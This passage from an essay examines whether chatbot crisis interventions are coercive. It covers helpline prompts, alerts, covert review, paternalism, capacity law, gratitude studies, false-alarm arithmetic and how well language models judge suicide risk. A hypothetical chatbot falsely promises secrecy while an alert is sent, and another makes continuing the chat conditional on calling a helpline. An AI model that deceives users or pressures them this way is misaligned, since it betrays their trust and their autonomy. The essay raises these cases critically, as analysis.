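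The definition allows people to coerce without meaning to, which Hempeler and colleagues regard as a strength. They cite two studies in which patients reported informal coercion but the nurses, in more than half the cases, said they had only used persuasion. This makes the definition easier to apply to chatbots, because nobody has to decide whether a language model can intend a threat. The company is responsible for the circumstances in which users read the chatbot's words, and it will find it harder to plead ignorance of their effect once someone has pointed it out.

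One weakness of their argument is that it relies on readers sharing their reactions to Alex and Mika. They assume that most readers will, but have not asked any. Another weakness is that the second condition still depends on a moral baseline, so the definition does not settle what a chatbot owes its users.

It may also be hard to say which fears are justified. Khalid and Brendel (2024), in *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, accept the general idea but note that patients bring different histories. A suggestion to take an antipsychotic may sound harmless to someone who has known only comfortable private clinics, but it may not sound like a choice to a poor patient who took such drugs while detained in public hospitals. They doubt that anyone can draw a clear line, and advise clinicians to ask patients how they understand their options.

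Something similar could happen to a user who keeps seeing a helpline number after turning it down. When OpenAI disclosed its policy of reporting some violent threats to the police, Al-Sibai wrote on the technology site Futurism that the news was buried in the middle of a long blog post and that people were furious. The policy did not cover suicidal users, but someone who saw only the headlines could easily think it did. If that person called the helpline for fear that refusing would bring the police, a harmless prompt would have worked like a threat. Hempeler and colleagues recommend that professionals tell patients outright that declining has no consequences other than those of going untreated. A chatbot could say the same in one sentence, provided it was true.

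### What makes patients feel coerced

A research programme backed by the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, asked patients about perceived coercion, which is how far a patient feels that other people controlled a decision about their care, whatever the patient's legal status. Its scale has four questions about admission to hospital: whose wishes had more influence, how much control the patient had, whether the patient chose to go or was made to, and how free they felt.

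For *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission*, Lidz, Hoge and colleagues (1995) interviewed 157 patients within 48 hours of their arrival at a state hospital in rural Virginia or a community hospital in Pennsylvania. Courts or doctors had committed 42% of them. Perceived coercion was most closely associated with legal status and procedural justice (being heard, told the truth and treated with respect while others make a decision about you). Force and threats were also associated with it, but only procedural justice was related to perceived coercion at both hospitals and among both voluntary and committed patients.

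A patient who is angry about being in hospital may report both that nobody listened and that nobody gave them a choice, so the two measures may partly reflect the same anger. In 1998 the same team published a study that partly addressed this problem. For 171 admissions, they compared the accounts of the patient, the admitting clinician and usually a relative or friend with the medical record, and judged which of nine behaviours, from persuasion to physical force, had probably occurred.

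Persuasion was the most common form of pressure, but in 49% of cases someone ordered or threatened the patient, made a show of force (such as calling security), or used physical or legal force. Legal force, orders, threats and shows of force were associated with much higher perceived coercion, while persuasion and inducements were not.

A statistical model based on force, verbal pressure and the patient's race explained 43.3% of the variation in how coerced patients felt. Black patients reported less coercion, but only at the Pennsylvania site. The researchers suspected that procedural justice, which the model did not include, accounted for some of the remaining variation. When staff and families in Pennsylvania used threats or orders, they nearly always tried persuasion or inducements as well, while in Virginia they did so in about three such cases in five. This difference suggests that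 local habits matter and can change.

Other researchers have mostly confirmed the main findings. In *Correlates of Perceived Coercion during Psychiatric Hospital Admission*, Cascardi and Poythress studied patients who had all initially been detained, and also found that legal status, procedural justice and negative pressures were related to perceived coercion. In *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 publications and found that perceived coercion was most consistently linked to legal status and to how staff treated patients. Results for age, sex and diagnosis were inconsistent.

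The reviewers also report that 22% to 25% of voluntary patients feel coerced, and that patients felt more coerced if they believed refusing treatment would lead to commitment or a police visit. The evidence on persuasion is less reassuring than in 1998, because one study linked persuasion to greater perceived coercion. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, and they warn against treating procedural justice as a miracle cure.

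Some patients accept pressure in hindsight. *Consumers' Perceptions of the Fairness and Effectiveness of Mandated Community Treatment* reports interviews with 104 people with schizophrenia or related disorders, about two-thirds of whom had been hospitalised involuntarily. When asked about the pressures and requirements they had experienced to stay in treatment, 62% considered them effective and 55% considered them fair. The participants had agreed to take part in research and mostly had mild symptoms, so the figures probably overstate approval among people who refuse treatment.

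None of these studies involved chatbots, and the MacArthur patients had all been hospitalised. Still, the findings give designers a reason to avoid orders and threats and to be honest about what happens next. They also show the limits of measuring coercion by asking users how they feel. A courteous system might make an intervention feel fairer even though it is still forced, and a user who never finds out that someone read their messages would report no coercion.

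### Chatbot behaviours on the scale

The table places six behaviours on Szmukler and Appelbaum's scale. The placements are judgements, and the last column gives the facts that would change them.

| Behaviour | Closest step | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated helpline prompts | Persuasion | The user has good reason to think that refusing will bring the police |
| Expressed concern ("I'm worried about you") | Persuasion, or interpersonal leverage if it plays on the user's attachment | The user has good reason to think the chatbot will leave if they say no |
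| "I can only continue if you call" | Threat, if the user is entitled to go on talking; otherwise an inducement | The user has someone else to talk to, so the threat does not coerce |
| A warning that someone may be notified | None, if it is a plain statement of what may happen | The company will call off the alert if the user obeys, which makes the warning a threat |
| A covert review | None, because the user is not asked to decide anything; it involves concealment | The user knew about the review and agreed to it beforehand |
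| An alert to a relative or the police | Compulsion, if the user has not agreed | The user chose the contact and can still cancel |

Helpline prompts are the best studied of these behaviours. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down outside help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first.

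Reminding a user ten times to seek outside help is not coercive if the user can ignore the reminders and go on talking. But it is poor persuasion if the chatbot never finds out why the user is saying no. Chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user from getting it in only 2% of them.

Less pressure was not always better, because the chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make the user more dependent on them. The four Claude models did keep asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and real users, unlike those in the tests, would explain themselves or change their minds.

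Mika's case suggests that whether expressed concern is as mild as it looks depends on what else the speaker controls. A chatbot that can end the conversation or set off an alert is in some ways more like her psychiatrist than like the peer support worker.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature warns users without threatening them. The notice includes suggestions for starting a conversation with the contact, and it does not make the alert conditional on the user's compliance. The user chose the contact and can remove them at any time, so the alert rests on earlier consent. How free that choice is depends partly on whether people can find the setting. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

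Covert review fits the scale worst, because the scale ranks ways of influencing a user's decisions, and a hidden reader doesn't ask the user to decide anything. *Pulitzer Center's Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads ChatGPT messages, including one member who felt she read people's diaries for a living. Reading a message doesn't coerce anyone, but it can lead to an alert or a police visit that the user had no chance to avoid or dispute. In psychiatry, the review *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* found that withheld or misleading information could itself make patients feel coerced.

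### One conversation, two versions

Suppose Dana, who is 34, tells a chatbot late at night that she keeps thinking about dying and does not want to phone anyone. She has named her sister as a contact but has forgotten doing so. In both versions of this case, the software flags her message, a reviewer reads the conversation, and the company texts her sister.

In the first version, the chatbot replies, "I'm really glad you told me. This stays between us. Before we go on, I need you to call the helpline." Dana calls but hangs up before anyone answers so that she can keep talking to the chatbot. Twenty minutes later, her sister rings after getting a message from the company.

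In the second case, the chatbot replies: "I'm glad you told me. Someone at the company may read this and may message your sister, because you chose her as your contact. That could happen whether or not you call anyone. There's a helpline if you want it, or you could text her first. We can also just keep talking." Dana swears at it, then texts her sister that she's having a bad night.

The chatbot is equally warm in both versions, and the company takes the same steps. The first reply contains a lie and a condition, and afterwards Dana has good reason never to confide in a chatbot again. The second uses persuasion and an accurate warning, but another user might have read that warning, written "forget it, I was joking" and closed the app. A company that chose the second version would need to find out how often that happened and what became of those users.

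### Can't the user just leave?

The comparison with locked wards is weak for most chatbot users, because they can close a chatbot that refuses to talk and open another within seconds. Nepal and colleagues tested 17. Losing access to one is usually a small loss, so even an unfair condition will rarely coerce these users. The fact that a chatbot company is private does not rule out coercion, however, since private individuals such as muggers can also coerce people.

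Being free to leave does not protect a person from coercion if the threat is that they will be made to leave. Hempeler and colleagues quote a patient who was free to go but took her pills because she believed staff would otherwise discharge her, and she was too ill to cope at home. A chatbot user can be in a similar position if they have told nobody else about their crisis. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR reported, had people close to her but told only ChatGPT. People who could help are not a real alternative for someone who cannot bring herself to tell them. A user's dependence on a chatbot does not by itself mean that the company has coerced them, but a company that sets conditions for continuing the conversation is using that dependence, whether it intends to or not.

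Users can also exercise their freedom to leave only if they know there is something to leave. Hempeler and colleagues cite a study of people recently admitted to a hospital in South London, in which two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to go. A user whose chatbot has promised secrecy has even less reason to close the chat before a reviewer reads what they wrote.

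Some consequences continue after the user leaves the chat. When OpenAI bans someone for planning violence, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal. An alert is harder to undo, because closing the app has no effect once a relative has read the message or an officer is on the way.

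## When overriding a person's wishes can be justified

An alert can be coercive and still be right. Most people would not wait for permission to grab a stranger who was about to step in front of a train. They might disagree about why grabbing the stranger was right, and the reason determines how long they may restrain the stranger.

Philosophers call overriding people's wishes for their own good "paternalism." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because he or she believes it will benefit them. By this definition, a company acts paternalistically if it messages a user's mother out of concern for the user. If it messages her only to avoid a lawsuit, it is not acting paternalistically, so a justification for paternalism does not apply.

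### Stopping someone to find out

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him, perhaps because he speaks another language, a bystander may seize him. This is the standard example of soft paternalism, the view that we may interfere only when a choice is not truly the person's own, or to find out whether it is. The view assumes that adults have a right to run their own lives, even badly, and that a choice made in ignorance, delusion or panic is not fully theirs. So the bystander may hold the man long enough to check whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander has to let him go, even if he means to die.

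Few people would let go of a suicidal man so quickly. Soft paternalists can answer that depression is common and distorts judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, since any of us might become depressed, we might all agree to short interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and, if so, to try to treat the depression. This argument is stronger for an emergency hold of a few days than for months of detention.

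It is hard to decide how voluntary a choice must be to deserve respect. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets the threshold at choices made "in a substantially voluntary way", which can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. Nearly everyone who considers suicide is in distress, so if distress alone disqualifies a choice, a soft paternalist can justify intervening in almost every case.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a person's own values from those that are mistaken only by someone else's, which helps in some cases. Suppose a woman has always cared most about seeing her children grow up, but in a deep depression she believes they would be better off without her. Preventing her suicide serves values she already holds. The distinction helps less when nobody knows the person well, because an intervener who appeals to her "true self" may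 be describing their own values instead of hers.

### Preventing a choice the person understands

A hard paternalist would sometimes keep holding the man on the bridge even after he has explained himself. Arneson gives the basic argument that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. A more careful version treats autonomy as one good among several. Death ends a person's autonomy along with everything else, so a small loss of liberty now may protect far more of it later. Mill himself made a similar argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery.

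Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, hold that concern for a person's good can sometimes justify restricting even autonomous actions. The legal scholar Pope notes that they defend this hard paternalism only in individual acts, not in policies. A doctor can make an exception for one patient she knows well, but a chatbot company mostly makes policies, because whatever it trains or programs the software to do applies to everyone who writes something similar.

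Followers of Kant object that hard paternalism treats a person as a mere means to their own good. Others argue that being respected as an independent person is part of what makes a life go well, so an intervention can lengthen someone's life and still leave them worse off. A more practical objection is that even if some interventions do more good than harm, the people who carry them out may be unable to tell which ones. In that case, a rule against all of them could have better results than case-by-case judgement.

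### One law for mental and physical illness

Mental health law in most countries allows a form of hard paternalism toward people with mental disorders. They can be detained and treated if clinicians consider them a risk to themselves or others, even when they understand their situation as well as a cancer patient who is allowed to refuse treatment and die.

Dawson and Szmukler (2006), in *Fusion of mental health and incapacity legislation*, proposed replacing separate mental health and incapacity laws with a single law for all illnesses. They start from the principle that doctors must respect a refusal by a patient with decision-making capacity. They add that mental disorder does not always remove capacity and that physical illness sometimes does. If both premises are true, the law should test capacity regardless of the kind of illness.

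In an emergency, their law would let professionals, sometimes including the police, step in if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone lacked capacity, provided no less restrictive option would work. Specialists would then examine the person at set intervals, and clinicians could give only immediately necessary treatment. The person would get legal advice and quick access to a tribunal. Within weeks, a court or tribunal would have to decide whether treatment could continue against the person's objections.

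Szmukler later debated the idea with the psychiatrist Brendan Kelly in *We should replace conventional mental health law with capacity-based law* (Szmukler and Kelly, 2016). Szmukler called the existing law discriminatory and cited research showing that around half of people on acute psychiatric wards retain capacity. He also objected that the law allows preventive detention of people with mental disorders who might harm others, while equally dangerous people without a disorder stay free until they commit an offence.

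Kelly answered that many countries also detain people with infectious tuberculosis, regardless of their mental capacity. He thought the proposal would only change the grounds on which the law discriminates. He cited the playwright Nathaniel Lee, whom Bethlem hospital detained in 1684. Lee complained that he and his doctors had called each other mad, and that they had outvoted him. Kelly suggested that under a capacity law, the doctors would outvote Lee about his capacity instead. Capacity can also change within an hour, and waiting for a patient to lose it could delay treatment.

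Dawson and Szmukler expected the opposite effect on timing, because doctors would no longer have to wait for danger. Both predictions could be right. A patient who loses capacity before becoming dangerous would get help sooner, and one who becomes dangerous while still having capacity would get it later or not at all.

Under one exception to the proposal, patients who repeatedly recover on medication and then refuse it might have to show that their capacity had lasted before doctors honoured the refusal. One critic replied that this would let doctors override capable patients, which the proposal set out to stop. Another reply, in *Mental health and incapacity legislation*, described a patient whom services treated until he could make his own decisions and then left to fend for himself. Services can respect a capable refusal and still offer help, but an overstretched service may use the refusal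 as a reason to stop.

Northern Ireland passed a single capacity-based law in 2016. Mental health law and capacity law mostly remain separate in the rest of the UK and in Ireland, according to *Unified mental health and capacity law* (2025).

### The case for abolition

Abolitionists would go further and forbid all involuntary psychiatric treatment. Their main legal text is the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which most countries have ratified. Article 12 gives disabled people, including those with mental health conditions, an equal right to make legally recognised decisions. Under Article 14, a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty.

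The UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted Article 12 strictly in its General Comment 1 of 2014, which Kelly quotes in arguing against Szmukler. The committee rejected capacity tests because authorities apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because they depend on an assessor accurately judging what goes on in someone's mind. It told countries to abolish substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another, and said that offering support alongside it would not be enough.

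The replacement is supported decision-making. A friend, advocate or fellow patient helps the person understand the options, weigh them and communicate a choice, but the person decides. Funk and Drew Bold (2020) explain in *WHO's QualityRights Initiative* that the committee considers detention forbidden even when a law adds further criteria, such as danger or a need for treatment. Both work for the World Health Organization and wrote to promote its programme. In joint guidance published in 2023, the organisation and the UN human rights office urged countries to remove coercion from their mental health laws.

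Clinicians reply that some people would die. Funk and Drew Bold quote Melvyn Freeman and colleagues, who argued that a ban "closes viable options for saving lives", and that this is especially tragic when someone is suicidal because illness has impaired their judgement. Freeman and colleagues would put the right to life first when rights conflict. Paul Appelbaum, who worked with Szmukler on the ranking of treatment pressures, gave the example of people with severe depression or psychosis who refuse to eat. Offering them support does little if they refuse the support as well.

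Organisations of psychiatric survivors argue that although laws always describe force as exceptional, the exceptions become routine. In an open letter, a group of users and survivors objected to a debate based on exceptional cases and invented scenarios, because the power to treat by force affects everyone who deals with the mental health system.

Recent Swiss figures give this reply some support. National medical guidelines have called coercion a last resort since 2015, yet *Coercive measures in psychiatry* (Jaeger and Theodoridou, 2026) reports that involuntary admissions rose by 34.2% between 2016 and 2023, and that the number of patients subjected to coercive measures rose by 55.8%. These are increases in absolute numbers, so they could partly reflect a larger population or more patients overall. The figures show that calling coercion a last resort does not keep it rare, but they do not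 show that the patients could have done without it.

Nobody can say how many people would die under full abolition of coercion, because every country still allows exceptions. Germany's temporary ban on most forced medication offers only a hint. Persuasion worked for most patients during the ban, but not all. In 2008, the Norwegian user organisation We Shall Overcome asked for something more limited than abolition, which was medication-free acute wards for people who avoided services because they feared forced drugs. *The Introduction of Medication-Free Mental Health Services in Norway* (Nyttingnes and Rugkåsa, 2021) describes how the government eventually required such services to be offered, despite psychiatrists' objections that the evidence was lacking. The two sides never agreed about forced medication, but people could support the new wards without settling that question.

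The argument for abolition is strongest against long detention and routine forced treatment. It is weaker against pulling someone back from a ledge, which bystanders would do for anyone, with or without a diagnosis.

### Whether patients are grateful later

Many clinicians defend commitment by saying that patients thank them afterwards. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory. Wertheimer, who devised the moral-baseline test, defended a modest version, in which later approval may show that it was reasonable to give the earlier refusal little weight, though it does not cancel that refusal.

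Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested the theory at hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission and re-interviewed 62% of them some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had at first denied needing hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had at first believed they needed hospital later said they had not.

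The patients did not become more grateful, however. They felt just as coerced as before and remembered the process as no fairer. Among patients who had said they did not need to be in hospital, 72% of those who had not felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 44% of those who had felt coerced. Of the involuntary patients who had said they did not need to be there, 61% still thought so.

In the largest study of how patients later judge their admission, involuntary patients in 11 European countries rated it from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55% gave a score above 5, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and background did not explain the gap. Local laws or the way staff treated people may have mattered, but the study did not test this.

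Many patients are missing from these percentages. Of the 4,651 eligible patients, 771 were too unwell to take part, 728 left before researchers could approach them, and 826 refused. The researchers interviewed the other 2,326 at the start, but only 1,497, about a third of those eligible, gave a rating at three months. If the patients who refused were angrier than the rest, the true approval rate is lower.

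A companion study in England found less approval. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to an interview and 396 were interviewed again a year later. Only 40% of those 396 thought their admission had been justified. Patients who had been more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission at the second interview. Initial symptoms and diagnosis made no clear difference.

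How a hospital uses force may also affect whether patients later approve of their admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which draws on data from ten European countries, found that 57.7% of patients given forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of other patients. It found no such link for seclusion or restraint.

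The best evidence for the capacity-based position comes from the Maudsley Hospital in London. Researchers there identified 115 patients who lacked capacity on admission and saw 94 of them again about a month later. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of those (83%) said the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Among the patients who still lacked capacity and could answer, 41% agreed with the doctors' decisions. The groups were small, and patients who regain capacity are also the ones whose treatment has worked. Agreeing with the doctors could also make a patient look more capable, although the researchers assessed capacity before they asked for opinions.

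Many patients have mixed views about their admission. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of the patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but just over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Some of the people Katsakou interviewed thought hospital had prevented further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. Other patients had no such doubts, including one quoted in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* who described losing control to the staff as "my first encounter with care".

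Most patients in studies of involuntary admission think in hindsight that they needed help, though a large minority do not. The majority's view weakens the claim that involuntary admission is always wrong, but it does not justify any particular admission, because nobody can tell beforehand which patients will later approve. The studies also leave out people who died because nobody intervened, some of whom might have been grateful for help. The theory that later approval justifies coercion does not cover people wrongly judged to be in danger, since they have nothing to recover from.

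### What carries over to a chatbot

A clinician can examine a patient, read the notes and phone a relative, but a chatbot usually has only what the user types. It may not know how old the user is, which country they are in, or whether they have been drinking.

This makes capacity very hard to test. Clinicians often use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview in which they explain the illness and the options, then probe how the patient understands and weighs them. *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients* (Owen, Szmukler and colleagues, 2013) notes that the tool gives no total score and was not designed to produce a pass or fail by itself. A chatbot could ask similar questions, but nobody would be there to judge the answers. In 2006, Dawson and Szmukler knew of no research on how reliably even doctors or police assess capacity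 in an emergency.

Different interventions need different amounts of evidence. A chatbot's inability to show that a user lacks capacity is therefore not enough reason for it never to override anyone. Nor should it always raise the alarm because it cannot rule out incapacity and death is irreversible.

A chatbot can ask a direct question, keep talking or offer a helpline without first judging the user's capacity, because the user can ignore all of these. Uncertainty about capacity is a reason to do more of this. Soft paternalism also supports these steps, because it requires first finding out what the person understands and wants, and a chatbot that ends the conversation loses its only way to do that.

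Alerting a relative without consent, or sending the police, needs much more evidence. In Mill's example, a bystander who stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge can let go once the man has explained himself. A company that calls the police cannot end the intervention this way, because other people then decide whether to detain the user and for how long. If the company relies on soft paternalism, its argument therefore supports only a short check, although the call could lead to a long detention. Uncertainty is a reason to hold back from these steps, except when someone writes that an attempt is under way. Then there may be no time to find out more, and the case for a brief rescue is close to Mill's.

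Human review falls between these extremes. It is the natural counterpart of Dawson and Szmukler's emergency rule, under which reasonable grounds for concern lead first to an assessment. But a reviewer who only reads the transcript has the same evidence as the software, even if they interpret it better. Review adds much more if a trained person can join the conversation, say who they are and ask questions. A user's advance consent can make some overrides unnecessary.

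Research on therapy chatbots has paid more attention to safety than to autonomy. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots acting as therapists. Safety and harm came up in 52 of them and autonomy in only 12. The most common safety worry was that a chatbot would handle a suicidal user badly, and the proposed remedies included detection systems, local helplines, contact details for trusted relatives and human supervision.

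AI crisis intervention also has weaker accountability than psychiatry, where a detained patient can usually challenge the decision before a court or tribunal. For *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications*, Deveci and Ekmekci (2026) examined the apps Wysa, Youper, Amaha and Yuna and interviewed five psychiatrists. They found gaps in crisis detection. They also found that the terms of service generally left much of the responsibility with the user, which would be unfair if the company had overridden that user's wishes.

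### Children and teenagers

Mill thought anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, but he reversed the burden of proof for children, so that anyone who objects to interference has to explain why adults should hold back. Children are still learning to judge risks, and an intervention may protect choices they will only be able to make as adults. Even the UN disability convention, which otherwise avoids the idea of "best interests", keeps it for children.

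Young people acquire judgement gradually rather than all at once at 18. English law allows a child under 16 to consent to treatment if they understand it well enough, although courts have sometimes overridden a teenager's refusal. Virginia has had a separate commitment standard for minors over 14, based on whether they can care for themselves in a way appropriate to their age. *Patients Requesting Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a letter from 2000, said that this did not seem very different from the adult rule. The main follow-up studies cannot show whether teenagers later approve of being overridden, because the European and English ones enrolled only adults aged 18 to 65.

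A chatbot that misjudges a user's age may alert the parents of a 19-year-old who was entitled to privacy, or let a 14-year-old decide as if they were an adult. The lower bar for intervening to protect minors makes the second mistake worse when the danger is serious. It also justifies asking more questions, involving a human reviewer sooner and, in serious cases, telling a responsible adult against the teenager's wishes.

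A chatbot that alerts an adult about a child in danger should not automatically choose a parent. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues describe a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped, and it replied that this showed how much the child cared about connection. A better system would recognise the danger, but if it messaged the parents without asking who was responsible, it might alert the abuser. Psychiatrists and social workers can talk to a child alone first, and a chatbot can at least ask whether it is safe for the parents to know.

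Anthropic's age rule could lead to a minor losing their account during a crisis, before they have reached another source of help. The duty to protect minors is also a reason to avoid this.

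## Deciding who is in danger

The strength of a company's evidence that a user is in danger depends on how accurately its software identifies people at risk. Even accurate software would mostly flag people who are not in danger, because suicide attempts are rare.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. These measures of accuracy don't determine how likely a flagged user is to be in danger, because that also depends on how common the danger is.

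As a hypothetical example, suppose software scans the conversations of 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 will attempt suicide. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 900 of those 1,000. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 5% of the 999,000 who will not, or 49,950 people.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would attempt suicide | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged, would not | 49,950 | 9,990 |
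| Total flagged | 50,850 | 10,890 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Missed | 100 | 100 |

The first column has about 55 false positives for every correct flag, and the second has about 11. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to reach about 99.9%. The second column is also optimistic, because the usual way to raise specificity is to require stronger signs of danger, which makes the software miss more people.

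These results are acceptable if a flag only brings up a helpline number. Nearly 50,000 wrongly flagged people see a prompt they can dismiss, and some of them are unhappy enough to welcome it. A flagged user's risk of 1.8% is 18 times the average user's, which is reason enough to offer a phone number. If the same flag sent the police, officers would visit 50,850 people to reach the 900 who were correctly flagged. Even the 8.3% in the second column is far below the "clear and convincing evidence" an American court needs to commit someone for a long period.

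A second check helps a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm the flags on 810 people in danger and about 2,500 others, so roughly a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would miss 190 people in danger instead of 100. A reviewer of the same transcript would share some of the software's mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Asking the user directly produces new evidence, though the user may not answer truthfully.

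The illustration also treats all signs of danger alike. Real danger is common among the few people who write that an attempt is under way. A detector that flagged only such statements would therefore be right far more often, but it would miss everyone who gives no such warning.

Real conversations show the same effect. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The software had flagged all six, but also 5 of the other 594, so 5 of its 11 flags were wrong despite a specificity of 99.2%.

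That detector also had an easier task than the one in the illustration, because it only had to recognise what people had written, not predict what they would do. About 1% of the Ash conversations contained such content. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an equally accurate detector scanned a group with that rate, about 15% of its flags would be correct. The study had only six real cases to find, so the detector's sensitivity is uncertain and could be as low as 54%.

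False alarms take up reviewers' time. Stamatis and colleagues ran the detector four times on each conversation. At first, they sent clinicians every conversation that the detector flagged at least once and Ash's built-in classifier missed. Of those 276 conversations, 231 contained nothing suicidal. The clinicians could not keep up, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the next batch.

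### What psychiatry can predict

Psychiatrists have no reliable way to decide who is in danger either. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research on how well risk factors such as depression and earlier self-harm predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), the results showed that predictions based only on risk factors do slightly better than chance. Franklin's team also found that prediction had not improved over the fifty years.

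Most of those studies tested one factor at a time and followed people for years. They provide little evidence about combinations of factors, and even less about who is in danger tonight, which a crisis clinician or a chatbot company needs to know.

Statistical models can combine many factors at once. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Most of the models ranked people well, usually giving a higher score to someone who later attempted or died by suicide than to someone who did not. But when the models predicted deaths, usually no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide, so the results from real patients were much the same as in the arithmetic above.

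Other researchers, including the epidemiologist Ronald Kessler, replied that a model with a low success rate can still be useful if the intervention is cheap and does little harm. This is a good argument for having a nurse phone a recently discharged patient, but not for detaining the patient.

### Who gets flagged

Some groups are more likely than others to be committed. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Phoebe Barnett and colleagues found that Black Caribbean and Black African patients had more than twice the odds of compulsory admission of white patients. A review led by Susan Walker that year found that involuntary patients were more likely than voluntary ones to be unemployed or receiving welfare. These comparisons cannot show how much of the gap comes from prejudice and how much from differences in illness, contact with the police, or how early people get help.

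Whatever the cause, software trained on these records could reproduce the pattern. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, warn that diagnoses and histories of coercion may reflect social inequality rather than stable clinical facts. A model trained to predict past commitments might therefore flag Black or poor patients more often, even without data on their race or income.

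Developers can train a chatbot's crisis detector on messages labelled by clinicians, without using commitment records. The detector could still be biased if those clinicians misunderstand some users' slang or dialect. To check for this, a company would have to compare false alarms across groups, which means collecting or guessing sensitive facts about its users.

### How well language models judge risk

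Researchers usually test language models on text that experts have rated. These tests measure whether the model agrees with the experts, but not whether either was right about the danger, because nobody finds out what happened to the people who wrote the text.

For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from an online suicide forum. A psychiatrist assigned each post one of four levels: a general mention of suicide; passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress; active suicidal thinking with signs such as planning; or a past or imminent attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the psychiatrist's grade most often, on 59% of posts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which cost more to run, each matched it on about 52%. All three models were within one level of the psychiatrist on about 88% of posts.

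OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies can use to screen messages, matched the psychiatrist about half the time but graded far too many posts at the most severe level. In one version of the test, it graded 69 of the 123 planning posts and 21 of the 54 passive posts as attempts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tool gives self-harm scores rather than grades, and the researchers chose the cut-offs by hand.

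Every method did worst on passive thoughts, where a message may express either a wish to be dead or ordinary despair. One psychiatrist wrote the grading rules, graded the posts and wrote the models' instructions, which probably made the models look better. But when two other psychiatrists regraded 20 of the posts, their grades never differed from his by more than one level.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested Mixtral, an open model from 2023, on the real chat histories of 100 girls and women aged 14 to 25 who had contacted krisenchat, a German crisis service. Four of the service's counsellors scored the chats on a 16-item scale. The sample had 25 people at each of four risk levels. Mixtral identified at best 31% of those at very high risk and was close to chance at picking out moderate risk. Its written assessment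 of one patient included her confirmation of a suicide plan, but its conclusion was that she had not explicitly expressed current suicidal thoughts.

Newer models would probably avoid that mistake, but better software cannot settle disagreements between the experts, because a model can only agree with some of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the four counsellors' agreement was 0.91 on whether someone was at low risk and only 0.63 on whether someone was at high risk.

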